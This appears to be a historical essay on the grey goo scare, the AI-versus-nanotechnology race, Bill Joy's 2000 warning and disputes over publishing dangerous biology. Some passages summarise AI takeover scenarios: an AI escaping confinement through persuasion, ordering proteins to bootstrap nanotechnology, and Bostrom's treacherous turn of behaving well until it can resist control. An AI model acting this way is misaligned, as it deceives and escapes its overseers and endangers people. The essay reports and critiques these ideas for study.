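In 2004 Drexler tried to end the scare he had started. He and Chris Phoenix argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that a factory can make products quickly, including parts for more factories, without containing anything able to live in the wild. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, published the same year, Drexler described such a factory as a bulky desktop machine, no more mobile than a printer, that would depend on purified chemicals and outside power. He argued that free-living replicators would be harder to build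 and less efficient, so manufacturers would have no reason to make them. He called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" and regretted giving it such a catchy name.

The argument is convincing about accidents, since a manufacturing machine that breaks down would not start consuming its surroundings. It does not rule out someone building a replicator as a weapon, because manufacturers' lack of interest in replicators would not deter a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Drexler conceded that physical law does not forbid such a weapon, and said the main danger was now what people might choose to do with nanotechnology under economic and military competition.

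A more basic objection is that Drexler's assemblers may not work. Open Philanthropy's list of critics includes the Royal Society, the physicist Richard Jones and Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a chemical reaction, but that there would be no room for the fingers and atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes join molecules without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and cannot make most of the hard materials Drexler wanted.

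Neither Drexler nor Smalley persuaded the other, but the technology has developed in the direction Smalley's side expected. The statistician Cosma Shalizi read *Engines of Creation* in about 1990 and believed it, but in 2004 he wrote on *Nanotechnology*, a web page he began in 1995, that he no longer did. In July 2026 he added that molecular technology keeps improving but has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". Even people Drexler inspired have ended up with something closer to wet, messy chemistry than to clockwork. Shalizi still admires the book and expects powerful molecular technologies, but he thinks they will resemble biology. If he is right, the most plausible self-replicating weapon is an engineered organism.

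### The race between AI and nanotechnology

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up Good's idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay written for a NASA symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this point the Singularity. He thought that Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that anyone could keep it locked up, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards has what amounts to years to come up with helpful-sounding advice that would free him.

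Vinge also thought that nobody could prevent the Singularity, because automation gives a great advantage to whoever has more of it. His essay was popular on the Extropians list, where many subscribers also expected Drexler's assemblers soon. They were therefore thinking about two world-changing technologies, and it mattered which came first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology. In 1999, when he was about twenty, he wrote that a war fought with nanotechnology would realistically come before 2015, and AI able to improve itself to superintelligence around 2020. He hoped a determined project could build the AI before such a war. This was much of the reason for the Singularity Institute, which he helped found the next year. At the time, he also assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. If so, the AI needed no special safeguards,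 and delaying it only gave people more time to destroy themselves with another technology.

He soon gave up the assumption. By 2001 he was writing about how to design what he called Friendly AI, a system whose goals would stay good for people as it became more intelligent. Later in the decade, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, but he now required that the AI be safe.

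### Bostrom's list and the order of inventions

Nick Bostrom's paper "Existential Risks" (2002) considered these worries alongside other ways humanity might end. He ranked the sudden disasters roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and said the order was meant to start a discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, a badly programmed superintelligence, a genetically engineered pathogen and, in sixth place, accidental grey goo. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25 per cent. He admitted that these were personal judgements, but they show how seriously a leading thinker in the field took assemblers at the time.

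Nanotechnology headed the list because Bostrom thought a destructive replicator would be much easier to build than a shield against it, which would leave a dangerous period between the weapon and the defence. He did not think a ban would help for long, because somebody will probably develop any feasible technology that promises large profits. But governments and funders can influence timing, so Bostrom proposed that they slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a principle he called differential technological development. Defensive acceleration, proposed in 2023, descends from it.

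The principle is sensible where the two kinds of technology are easy to tell apart. A vaccine factory protects people and is a poor weapon. The distinction is much harder to make with nanotechnology, since Drexler's shields would need assemblers too. Von Neumann had made the same complaint in 1955 about separating useful technologies from harmful ones. Freitas and Merkle concluded that trying to block nanotechnology research would make the world more dangerous, because it would fail to stop the worst people and would mostly hold back those working on defences.

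Superintelligence might avoid this difficulty by providing the defense itself. In a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom argued that people would probably have to face the risks of superintelligence eventually. If they built it first and it turned out well, it could protect them from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive that and then still face the risks of superintelligence. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimize the overall risk.

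### Moore's Law of Mad Science

Yudkowsky published a fuller version of the argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He compared policies by how many people they require. A single group can speed up a good technology, but slowing a bad one takes a majority, and abandoning it takes everybody. Szilard's 1939 campaign for secrecy also required everybody to cooperate.

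Yudkowsky decided which of two technologies should come first by asking whether either would help with the other. He argued that friendly AI should help a great deal with nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology would not help anyone make AI friendly. The huge computers nanotechnology made possible might even do harm, because enough computing power lets people build an AI they understand less well. In the same argument he offered Moore's Law of Mad Science, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

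The name plays on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or every eighteen months in a popular version. The usual source for the joke is Yudkowsky's chapter, which he had circulated in draft in 2006. People now quote the joke mostly when discussing home-made viruses, but in the chapter it directly follows a remark about computing power and careless AI developers.

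Taken literally, the law would make the number of people able to destroy the world grow very quickly. The threshold would fall by 15 IQ points, or one standard deviation, every 22.5 years. In a world of eight billion people, about 250,000 would have an IQ of at least 160, about 11 million at least 145 and about 180 million at least 130. A fall from 160 to 145 would therefore multiply the number of able people, which is N in the formula for yearly risk, by more than forty.

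Nobody has measured the threshold, and people are often held back by something other than a lack of intelligence. The Livermore physicists lacked plutonium, and Aum's engineers lacked practical experience. But the joke fits the way kits and software reduce the skill their users need.

### The machine that finds the recipe

Much of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is about what an unfriendly AI might do with its intelligence. In one scenario, a superhuman AI connected only to the internet learns to predict how proteins fold. It orders proteins from commercial laboratories and persuades or pays somebody to mix them. The mixture forms a primitive molecular factory, which builds a better one, and within perhaps a week the AI has its own nanotechnology. The AI is a danger to people because it has other uses for their atoms, not because it hates them.

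In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI discovers the recipe and follows it for its own reason, whereas in Drexler's book the danger came from what people might do with a weapon they had used AI to design. Counting people like Asahara would give no warning of an AI acting this way, and restricting what it tells its users would not prevent it.

One step of the scenario has partly come true without superintelligence. By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many natural proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. It has not led to a molecular factory, which would require proteins that work together as machines, and probably many failed experiments. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a web page for the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies less on Drexler's rigid machines. It treats living organisms as nanoscale engineering and as a guide to what an AI smarter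 than people might build. That is a better foundation because organisms exist, but it does not show how long the invention would take, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a separate question.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom turned the idea into a general theory. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have a goal as pointless as making paperclips. Whatever its goal, it would usually be more likely to achieve it if it stayed switched on and had more resources, so it would have a reason to resist control. A machine that understood this might behave well while it was weak and turn on its makers only when they could no longer stop it. This possibility, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn, makes good behaviour during testing weak evidence of good behaviour later.

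In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build a system that eventually becomes better than they are at designing AI. It improves itself until it has superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion and invention, then prepares in secret and strikes. One possible method he describes is for tiny factories hidden all over the world to release nerve gas or mosquito-sized robots at the same moment. He thought the machine would probably find a more effective method than any he could imagine. Even without an attack, people might die because the machine covered the Earth with its own power stations and factories.

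Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Futures*, found it much clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work on the subject. The book brought the fear of AI to far more readers than mailing lists could. In twelve years badly programmed superintelligence had gone from fourth on Bostrom's list to the subject of a whole book. But in 2014 Bostrom still thought it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, if people could solve the problem of control.

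### Whether AI should have come first

Suppose that nanotechnology has a chance n of destroying humanity if people face it alone, that superintelligence has a chance s of doing so, and that a superintelligence which turns out well removes the danger from nanotechnology. Then:

chance of survival, nanotechnology first = (1 − n) × (1 − s)

chance of survival, AI first = 1 − s

Building AI first looks better whatever the numbers, because the second line leaves out a danger that the first includes. If n is 20 per cent and s is 30 per cent, for instance, the chance is 56 per cent on the first line and 70 per cent on the second.

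But s is unlikely to be the same in both lines, because somebody who hurries to beat nanotechnology has less time to make the AI safe. In this example, the advantage disappears if the hurry raises s from 30 to 44 per cent. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks, which build up for as long as people live in a dangerous situation, from step risks, which come with a single transition. Asteroids are a state risk, and the arrival of superintelligence is mainly a step risk. Delay adds to state risks but may reduce step risks if people use the time well. The case for hurrying therefore depends on other dangers building up faster than research on control makes AI safer.

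The dates Yudkowsky gave in 1999 made it look reasonable to hurry to build AI. But no one has built assemblers or fought a war with them. Capable AI systems came first because they turned out to be easier to build, not because anyone followed his plan. Anyone who had rushed a dangerous AI project in 2005 to get ahead of nanotechnology would have taken a large risk to avoid a much more distant one. The same argument could be made about engineered pathogens, which are a more realistic threat. It would require an estimate of how soon a pathogen could end civilization, and any such estimate should be treated with caution because Yudkowsky's dates for nanotechnology were badly wrong.

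Drexler expected in 1986 that AI would speed up the design of assemblers. If he was right, building AI first brings both the weapon and the defence closer, because the same system could design either. Yudkowsky himself noted that attack usually takes less sophistication than defence, and that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests. To keep people safe, a friendly superintelligence would have to invent a defence and also stop everyone else from using the recipes that other AI systems might find. This would give it, or its owners, power over the whole world, which a dictator could use as easily as a rescuer.

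Good later lost faith in his own version of the argument. In a 1998 autobiography, submitted for an award from the IEEE Computer Society, he recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Barrat got a copy of the autobiography from Good's former assistant after Good died in 2009.

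Competition is a serious problem for the argument, because even a careful developer has to finish before careless ones do. If being careful takes ten years and a rival can build a dangerous system in five, the careful developer has to hurry, persuade the rival to wait or lose the race. Yudkowsky called speeding up a good technology a local strategy, meaning that one group can do it without asking anyone else. Unlike a vaccine, safe superintelligence doesn't fit that description if someone else can build an unsafe one sooner.

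## Bill Joy's warning of 2000 and the replies to it

Good and Yudkowsky had both hoped that a sufficiently clever machine would protect people from other inventions. Bill Joy thought it would be safer not to make some of those inventions. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He had written much of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that ran a good part of the early internet, and had helped develop the programming language Java. In April 2000 he published a long essay in *Wired*, a magazine that had championed new technology for most of a decade and whose readers were not used to industry leaders calling for restraint.

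### A conversation in a hotel bar

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dated his unease to the autumn of 1998. After a technology conference, he was sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, joined them. Kurzweil expected people to become robots or merge with them, and Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such talk as science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and one passage troubled him most.

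The passage described two possible outcomes if machines could do everything better than people. People might gradually leave their decisions to the machines, because the machines decided better, until they were so dependent that turning them off would amount to suicide. Or a small elite might keep control of the machines and have no further use for everyone else. Readers learned only when they turned the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He began handing the book to friends and watching them discover who had written the passage.

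Joy's friends were less alarmed than he was. Danny Hillis, who had built some of the fastest computers of the day, told him the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy then remembered Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a contagious disease in revenge. Joy wrote, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist."

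The essay therefore contains two separate fears. In Kaczynski's scenario, people lose control of their machines because relying on them is convenient, and nobody builds a weapon. In Herbert's, one skilled and furious person is enough to cause a catastrophe. Joy moved freely between the two, but only the second concerns recipes for ruin.

### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Joy's argument about individuals has four steps.

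1. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information. Biological and chemical weapons programmes usually needed large facilities.
2. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which Joy abbreviated to GNR, need none of these things. Knowledge alone is enough to use them, and people can copy knowledge freely, whereas they have to mine and refine uranium.
3. What these technologies produce can copy itself, so the damage can far exceed anything the user could have made by hand.
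4. Individuals and small groups will therefore have destructive power that only states used to have.

Joy used the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for mass destruction that requires knowledge but no rare materials or large facilities. The term is broader than "recipe for ruin". It would include a plague that killed a million people and that only a few dozen virologists could make, even though such a plague would be hard to make and would not end civilization.

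The third step gave the essay much of its force. A bomb goes off once, Joy wrote, "but one bot can become many." In an interview with Casey Walker, he compared such a bot to an epidemic that spreads until it reaches some limit. In May 2000 the "I Love You" computer virus spread around the world from the Philippines. According to The Harvard Crimson, Joy told an audience the next day that someone might soon distribute a "self-propagating bomb" as easily.

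Joy offered no probability of his own. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance" of surviving. Both estimates are personal judgements, and neither separates the danger posed by individuals from other dangers.

The first step oversimplifies the past. Aum Shinrikyo made its first sarin on a laboratory bench, not in a factory. So for chemical weapons, knowledge and ordinary supplies were already enough to kill a few people, but not the population of a city.

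### Giving up the knowledge

Joy considered and rejected two other ways out. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. Drexler's active shields might attack the living world, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. The only realistic choice he saw was relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and, to prevent their development, not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

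He worried that momentum would carry the work forward, as it had at Los Alamos. The physicists there had begun for fear of a German bomb, but they went on after Germany surrendered because, he thought, the first test was so near. (He also repeated the figure of three in a million for the chance of setting fire to the air, as if the physicists had calculated it.)

Joy's hopeful example was the American decision to give up biological weapons. In his account, these weapons took enormous effort to create, but hostile states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer without them. Freeman Dyson told the story more fully in The New York Review of Books in February 2003. The biologist Matthew Meselson, a neighbour and friend of Henry Kissinger, persuaded him that the programme endangered Americans more than their enemies, and Kissinger persuaded President Nixon. Nixon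 ended it in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same, and an international ban followed in 1972.

The example doesn't fit Joy's proposal well. Nixon gave up a weapon that his own advisers could hardly imagine using, not the whole field of microbiology, and he kept research on vaccines and other defences. Companies expected to make fortunes from genetics and nanotechnology, and Joy himself pointed out that these fields, unlike nuclear technology, do not divide neatly into commercial and military work. Even Nixon's reasons may not last. The Hoover Institution (2025) has published a warning that a biological weapon aimed at people with particular DNA would undermine one of the three he gave.

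Verification was harder still. Joy wanted a system like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories. But the 1972 convention has no inspectors, so there was no existing system to scale up. The Soviet Union signed it and went on developing and stockpiling the weapons until 1991, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections. Joy did recognize that forbidden work is harder to detect the more it looks like permitted work. To help inspectors, he proposed an oath for scientists, protection for company secrets and a duty to report dangerous projects. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, one of the first press reactions, called the essay a landmark but the verification scheme not very practical.

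Joy followed the essay with a list of proposals in *The Washington Post*. Besides the oath and relinquishment, he suggested an international body to examine new technologies in public, international control of some knowledge, and strict liability, so that companies would have to buy insurance against the harm they might do. The insurance proposal is the most original because it would give insurers a financial reason to check laboratories, but it would work only for disasters that left the insurer able to pay.

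Joy never published a fuller plan. Reiss (2003) interviewed him for *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* soon after Joy left Sun. Joy stood by everything in the essay and had drafted two books to follow it. The first was a warning, which he thought nobody needed after the attacks of September 2001. The second proposed remedies, and he was holding it back because they did not satisfy him. By then he wanted scientists to police themselves and distrusted large government surveillance programmes, so it is unclear who would have enforced relinquishment against a scientist who refused.

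### The missing atomic car

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had left society out. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) began with a forecast from 1940. R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, had told magazine readers that uranium-235 would soon heat and light their homes, that a power plant the size of a typewriter would drive their cars, and that families would make most journeys by nuclear rocket. He wrote that the remaining difficulties were "difficulties of detail." As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it had about 100.

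Langer had reasoned from the technology alone, so he missed the costs, the military interests, the protesters and the regulators. Brown and Duguid called this kind of reasoning technological determinism, the belief that technology determines what happens to society, so that anyone who understands the technology can predict the future. They thought optimists and pessimists were equally prone to it. In their view, technology and society shape each other as they evolve.

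Their recent example was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s. Then European governments restricted it, Indian protesters attacked seed companies, and farmers uprooted crops they feared they could not sell. A modified maize called StarLink, which had earned one firm less than $1 million in licensing fees, got into food crops and was costing the firm hundreds of millions. Brown and Duguid quoted a supporter of the industry who pronounced food biotechnology dead, but farmers planted more than four times as much land with modified crops in 2019 as in 2000, mostly in the Americas. Public resistance had determined where the technology spread but had not stopped it.

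The comparison with Langer has a more serious weakness. The household reactor needed millions of buyers, so a society could block it by not wanting it. Someone who wants to release a plague needs no customers, so consumers' distaste is no obstacle. Laws and professional norms may still make it harder for that person to learn the techniques or buy the equipment.

Brown and Duguid's second argument was about self-replication. Thomas Malthus had calculated that in two centuries population would grow 256-fold and food only ninefold, but population grew about sixfold and farming kept up. Everything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, they argued, and people can change those surroundings, as they did with drains, health codes and handwashing. A virus that is too deadly, for example, kills the hosts it needs to spread. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had told them much the same about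 artificial replicators, which then existed only as designs for carefully controlled conditions.

This argument is sound for machines but less so for disease. The pressure on a virus not to be too deadly acts over many generations, and a great many hosts can die in the meantime. A fungus that spread among the world's amphibians in the late twentieth century has probably wiped out dozens of species. Humans, unlike amphibians, can organise a quarantine, and Brown and Duguid counted heavily on that ability.

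They also warned that exaggerating a danger does harm. Malthus's calculations had helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor, and fear of new technology might make civil liberties look like a luxury. Joy shared this worry, telling Reiss that people paid too little attention to the risk of a police state. Brown and Duguid hoped that Joy's warning would prove false because people had heeded it. If that can happen, the absence of the disasters he feared over the past quarter of a century is neither proof that he was wrong nor evidence that he was right.

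### How much to give up

Kurzweil, whose book had set Joy worrying, agreed with him about most of the dangers. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that in debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies were impossible. He expected that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

Kurzweil got his dates by assuming that progress speeds up. In remarks printed in Partisan Review (2002), he recalled a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil accepted the estimate at the current rate of progress, but he believed that the rate doubled every ten years. On that assumption, the first decade brings about 14 years' worth of progress, the second 29 and the third 58, so a hundred years' worth takes about thirty. The arithmetic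 is right, but the assumption of a single doubling rate is weak, since computer chips have improved far faster than methods for placing atoms one by one.

Kurzweil thought Joy's remedy was too broad. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology like a single project, because it came out of a trend towards smaller parts in every industry, and that giving up whole fields would also mean giving up treatments for cancer. He too quoted Kaczynski, who had written that nobody can get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep the good. Kurzweil also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave it to terrorists and other irresponsible people.

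Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, under which researchers would give up particular dangerous designs. Drexler's Foresight Institute had drafted a guideline against building anything that could replicate in a natural environment. Merkle had suggested a "broadcast architecture", in which a replicator has to receive its instructions from a central computer, so that its owners can stop it by ending the transmission. Kurzweil admitted that this would not work in biology, where every cell carries its own DNA. The best safeguard on offer was therefore limited to nanotechnological replicators, which nobody had yet built, and gave no protection against the biotechnology already in use.

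For the remaining danger he relied on defence, and he used computer viruses as his test case. People had once feared that these would destroy computer networks, but antivirus software had kept the damage to well under a tenth of one per cent of the networks' benefits. He expected an even stronger response to anything that could kill. The response to Covid-19 was strong, as he expected, but its speed was less reassuring. Scientists designed a vaccine within weeks of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, yet about 1.5 million people had died by official counts when Britain approved the first fully trialled vaccine in December 2020. Computer viruses are also an easier case, because an infected computer can be wiped and restored from a backup. In a later talk quoted in Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*, Joy said he thought the whole approach was mistaken,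 because more technology cannot solve the problem of managing technology.

The philosopher Max More argued against Joy more harshly in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He wrote that six billion people would never agree to give up such useful technologies, and that if only the responsible ones did, they would disarm themselves. He also thought it immoral to leave people to die of diseases that the technologies might cure. Unlike most later writers, he called the danger of genetic engineering insignificant beside that of nanotechnology and runaway AI, and left it out of his discussion.

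More and Kurzweil were both surely right that a worldwide ban on these fields would have failed. But they assumed that dangerous people would develop the technology if respectable laboratories stopped. A government might, but Aum Shinrikyo, despite its money and scientists, developed nothing new, and what success it had came from methods others had already published. Groups like that copy discoveries, so respectable laboratories may keep a particular discovery from them for a long time by choosing not to make it.

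The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that nobody could choose well which technologies to give up. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him as saying that people can't tell even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, yet Joy wanted such judgements in advance. This is a strong objection to judging all of genetics, but a weak one to forgoing a more contagious form of smallpox, which has few benefits to weigh.

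### Dyson and the word "thereafter"

In January 2001 the World Economic Forum invited Joy and Dyson to Davos to debate whether technology was out of control. The organisers asked Dyson, who had advised John Phillips on his student bomb design, to take an extreme libertarian position to make the debate interesting. He agreed that the dangers Joy described were real, but thought Joy had ignored how well biologists could regulate themselves. In the mid-1970s, soon after biologists learned to splice genes, Maxine Singer, Paul Berg and others called for a halt to the experiments. Laboratories everywhere stopped them for ten months while two international conferences worked out rules, which forbade the most dangerous experiments. Dyson knew of no serious harm from gene-splicing in the 25 years since.

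The halt may have turned out well partly because the experiments were safer than their inventors had feared. It was also easier to arrange because few laboratories could do the work and none had yet built a business on it. Still, scientists had briefly relinquished a narrow area of research, and it had worked. Dyson's example is closer to Kurzweil's proposal than to either side of the debate at Davos.

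Dyson's deeper objection was to censorship. He cited John Milton, who in 1644 urged the English Parliament not to require a licence for printing. Books could be deadly in a century of religious wars, and Milton agreed that the state should watch them and punish the harmful ones "thereafter", once they had done damage. Dyson asked his audience to replace the word "book" with "experiment" in Milton's argument.

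Milton's rule works only if society survives the first offence. A pamphlet might help to start a war, but there would still be a Parliament to punish the printer and learn from the mistake. Nobody could do either after an experiment that ended civilization. The rule is still a good one for nearly all experiments, because their worst result is a local outbreak, and Joy never explained how a censor would recognise the exceptions.

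### What arrived

Joy gave dates for several of his forecasts, and most of them can now be compared with events.

| Forecast in 2000 | Joy's date | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics built from single molecules matures and makes large profits | By 2010 | It has remained mostly a research subject |
| The breakthrough that makes assemblers possible | By about 2020 | Nobody has built an assembler |
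| Computers a million times as powerful as a personal computer of 2000 | By 2030 | A good graphics card is tens of thousands of times as powerful |
| An intelligent robot, and soon afterwards robots that make improved copies of themselves | Possible by 2030 | AI software outperforms experts at many intellectual tasks, but no robot builds its own successors unaided |

Joy was nearly right about computing power, though it came from ordinary silicon chips rather than the technology he expected. The nanotechnology he feared most did not arrive. Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, suggests that the essay may have helped steer the American government's nanotechnology programme away from Drexler's assemblers. There is little evidence for this. President Clinton had announced the programme before the essay appeared, and Richard Smalley, one of the chemists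 who campaigned for the programme, already thought assemblers were impossible.

Joy's critics did worse on AI. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old, and cited a conference of robotics experts who had rated the chance of robots displacing people at zero out of five. They had criticised Langer for extrapolating from a success, but they extrapolated from AI's failures in much the same way. *The Register* raised the possibility that some law of nature prevents a machine from being more intelligent than its inventor. Three years earlier, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, whom none of its programmers could have beaten.

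Gene editing with CRISPR, which biologists developed in 2012, is cheap and precise, but no individual is known to have released an engineered plague. Pethokoukis finds the technology more promising than frightening. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020, according to UnHerd. Covid-19 was easily large enough, so the result depended on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. The bet was still unsettled in June 2021, when Rees returned to it in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021). Even a win for Rees would be little evidence about Joy's "extreme individuals", because a leak from a research institute would be an accident at an organisation with trained staff and a large budget.

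The second step of Joy's argument, that knowledge alone would be enough, has held up best for software. One student in Manila could write the "I Love You" virus because a program needs no ingredients and works the same on every similar machine. Bill Gates has warned that AI will greatly reduce the skill needed for serious attacks of this kind, according to International Business Times' *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Be 'Worst Source of Injustice'*. A biologist still has to obtain materials and get living things to grow, which takes tacit knowledge that Joy did not discuss. The question of whether AI can supply that knowledge led Amodei (2026) to return to Joy's warning in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

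### Whether self-replication was the right dividing line

Joy used self-replication to separate the new dangers from those of the twentieth century. But smallpox copies itself, and the Soviet Union had made it into a weapon decades before he wrote. Many other things that copy themselves, such as the vaccine strain of anthrax that Aum sprayed over Tokyo, do little or no harm. A weapon could also end civilization without copying itself, as Kahn's Doomsday Machine would have done.

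Self-replication makes a weapon cheaper, because its maker pays only for the first copy. But the first copy may be very hard to make. Aum's biologists failed to make one, and nobody has built one of Drexler's assemblers in forty years. A better way to judge any technology on Joy's list would be to ask how many people could make a first working copy, and whether anyone could then stop it from spreading.

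The three technologies have little in common by that test. A virus needs hosts, who can isolate themselves or get vaccinated. An assembler, if one were ever built, would need energy and the right elements. Joy imagined intelligent robots multiplying by building new bodies. But an AI system is a set of files that anyone who has them can copy in hours, and the copies can run on existing computers. The largest systems need computers that are expensive and hard to hide.

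## Disputes over publishing dangerous biology, 2001 to 2026

What biologists publish partly determines how many people could make a first working copy of a dangerous organism. Joy had worried about dangerous knowledge in general. The year after his essay, people argued about a particular paper, which reported an Australian experiment on mice, and they have had much the same argument several times since.

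### The mousepox surprise

Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw were trying to control the plagues of mice that ruin Australian crops. They altered the mousepox virus, which is harmless to people, hoping to make mice infertile. The altered virus killed the mice instead, including some they had vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed about 30 per cent of the people it infected until a worldwide vaccination campaign eradicated it in the 1970s. If a similar alteration worked in smallpox, the vaccine might fail.

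According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the two researchers had mentioned in their proposal that they might create a virus lethal to mice, but they thought this unlikely because earlier test mice had been resistant. Two committees reviewed the proposal, and Jackson said that neither raised any concern beyond routine containment. The committees considered what the virus might do to people and the environment, but nobody seems to have asked how someone else might use the results.

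Before publishing, Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the work. The Australian government found no breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and did not object. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Virology* in February 2001.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the quarrel that followed. Supporters of publication mainly argued that another group might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous it was. Critics replied that telling the world how someone might make smallpox worse could only do harm. Another team at the same institution thought nobody should have attempted the experiment, because the result was predictable. Others thought publishing the result had helped by showing that a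 vaccine alone was not enough, which encouraged work on drugs against smallpox.

Jackson later said that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a related virus. If so, suppressing his own paper would have hidden little from specialists. But most people who might want to misuse the result are not specialists, and the earlier papers had attracted almost no press coverage. The mousepox paper was also only part of a recipe, because a reader would still have needed smallpox, which only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially keep.

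By the time of *The mousepox experience* (2009), an interview with Jackson and Ramshaw, dual use had become a main subject of debate in science policy. The American National Research Council had introduced the term "dual use dilemma" in 2004 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015, *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*). The council's report listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved extra scrutiny. The US government then set up a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which soon had to consider one of the deadliest viruses in history.

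### The 1918 influenza genome

The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed more than 50 million of the world's roughly 1.85 billion people. By 2005 scientists had worked out the virus's full genome from preserved tissue, including some from a woman buried in frozen ground for more than 75 years. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* (2012) reports that the researchers, the journal editors and the advisory board all thought the benefits of publication far exceeded the risks. Late objections from government agencies and the US health secretary nearly stopped publication, but *Nature* and *Science* published the work in October 2005. The genome also went into GenBank, a free public database.

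Within days Ray Kurzweil called for the 1918 flu genome to be removed, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005). He had argued with Joy in 2000 about how much research to give up, but on 17 October 2005 the two published a joint article in *The New York Times* headlined "Recipe for Destruction". In a passage reprinted by NYU Journalism, they called the genome "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction". They thought publishing it was even more dangerous than publishing precise plans for an atomic bomb.

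Their first reason was that a virus needs no plutonium or enriched uranium, so a person with the genome would be much closer to having a weapon than a person with a bomb design. Their second was that the virus could kill many more people, because a bomb destroys part of one city while an infection spreads.

Kurzweil and Joy would have let scientists publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might explain the virus's severity, but share the full genome only with people who gave security assurances. They wanted international agreements to limit such publications and, as Foresight Institute reported, "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses.

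Their article also contains the phrase "recipes for weapons of mass destruction". Nielsen may have arrived at his similar phrase independently, since a recipe is an obvious comparison for dangerous instructions. *Dual-use decision making*, for example, calls the possible misuse of the mousepox research "a recipe for a deadly pandemic".

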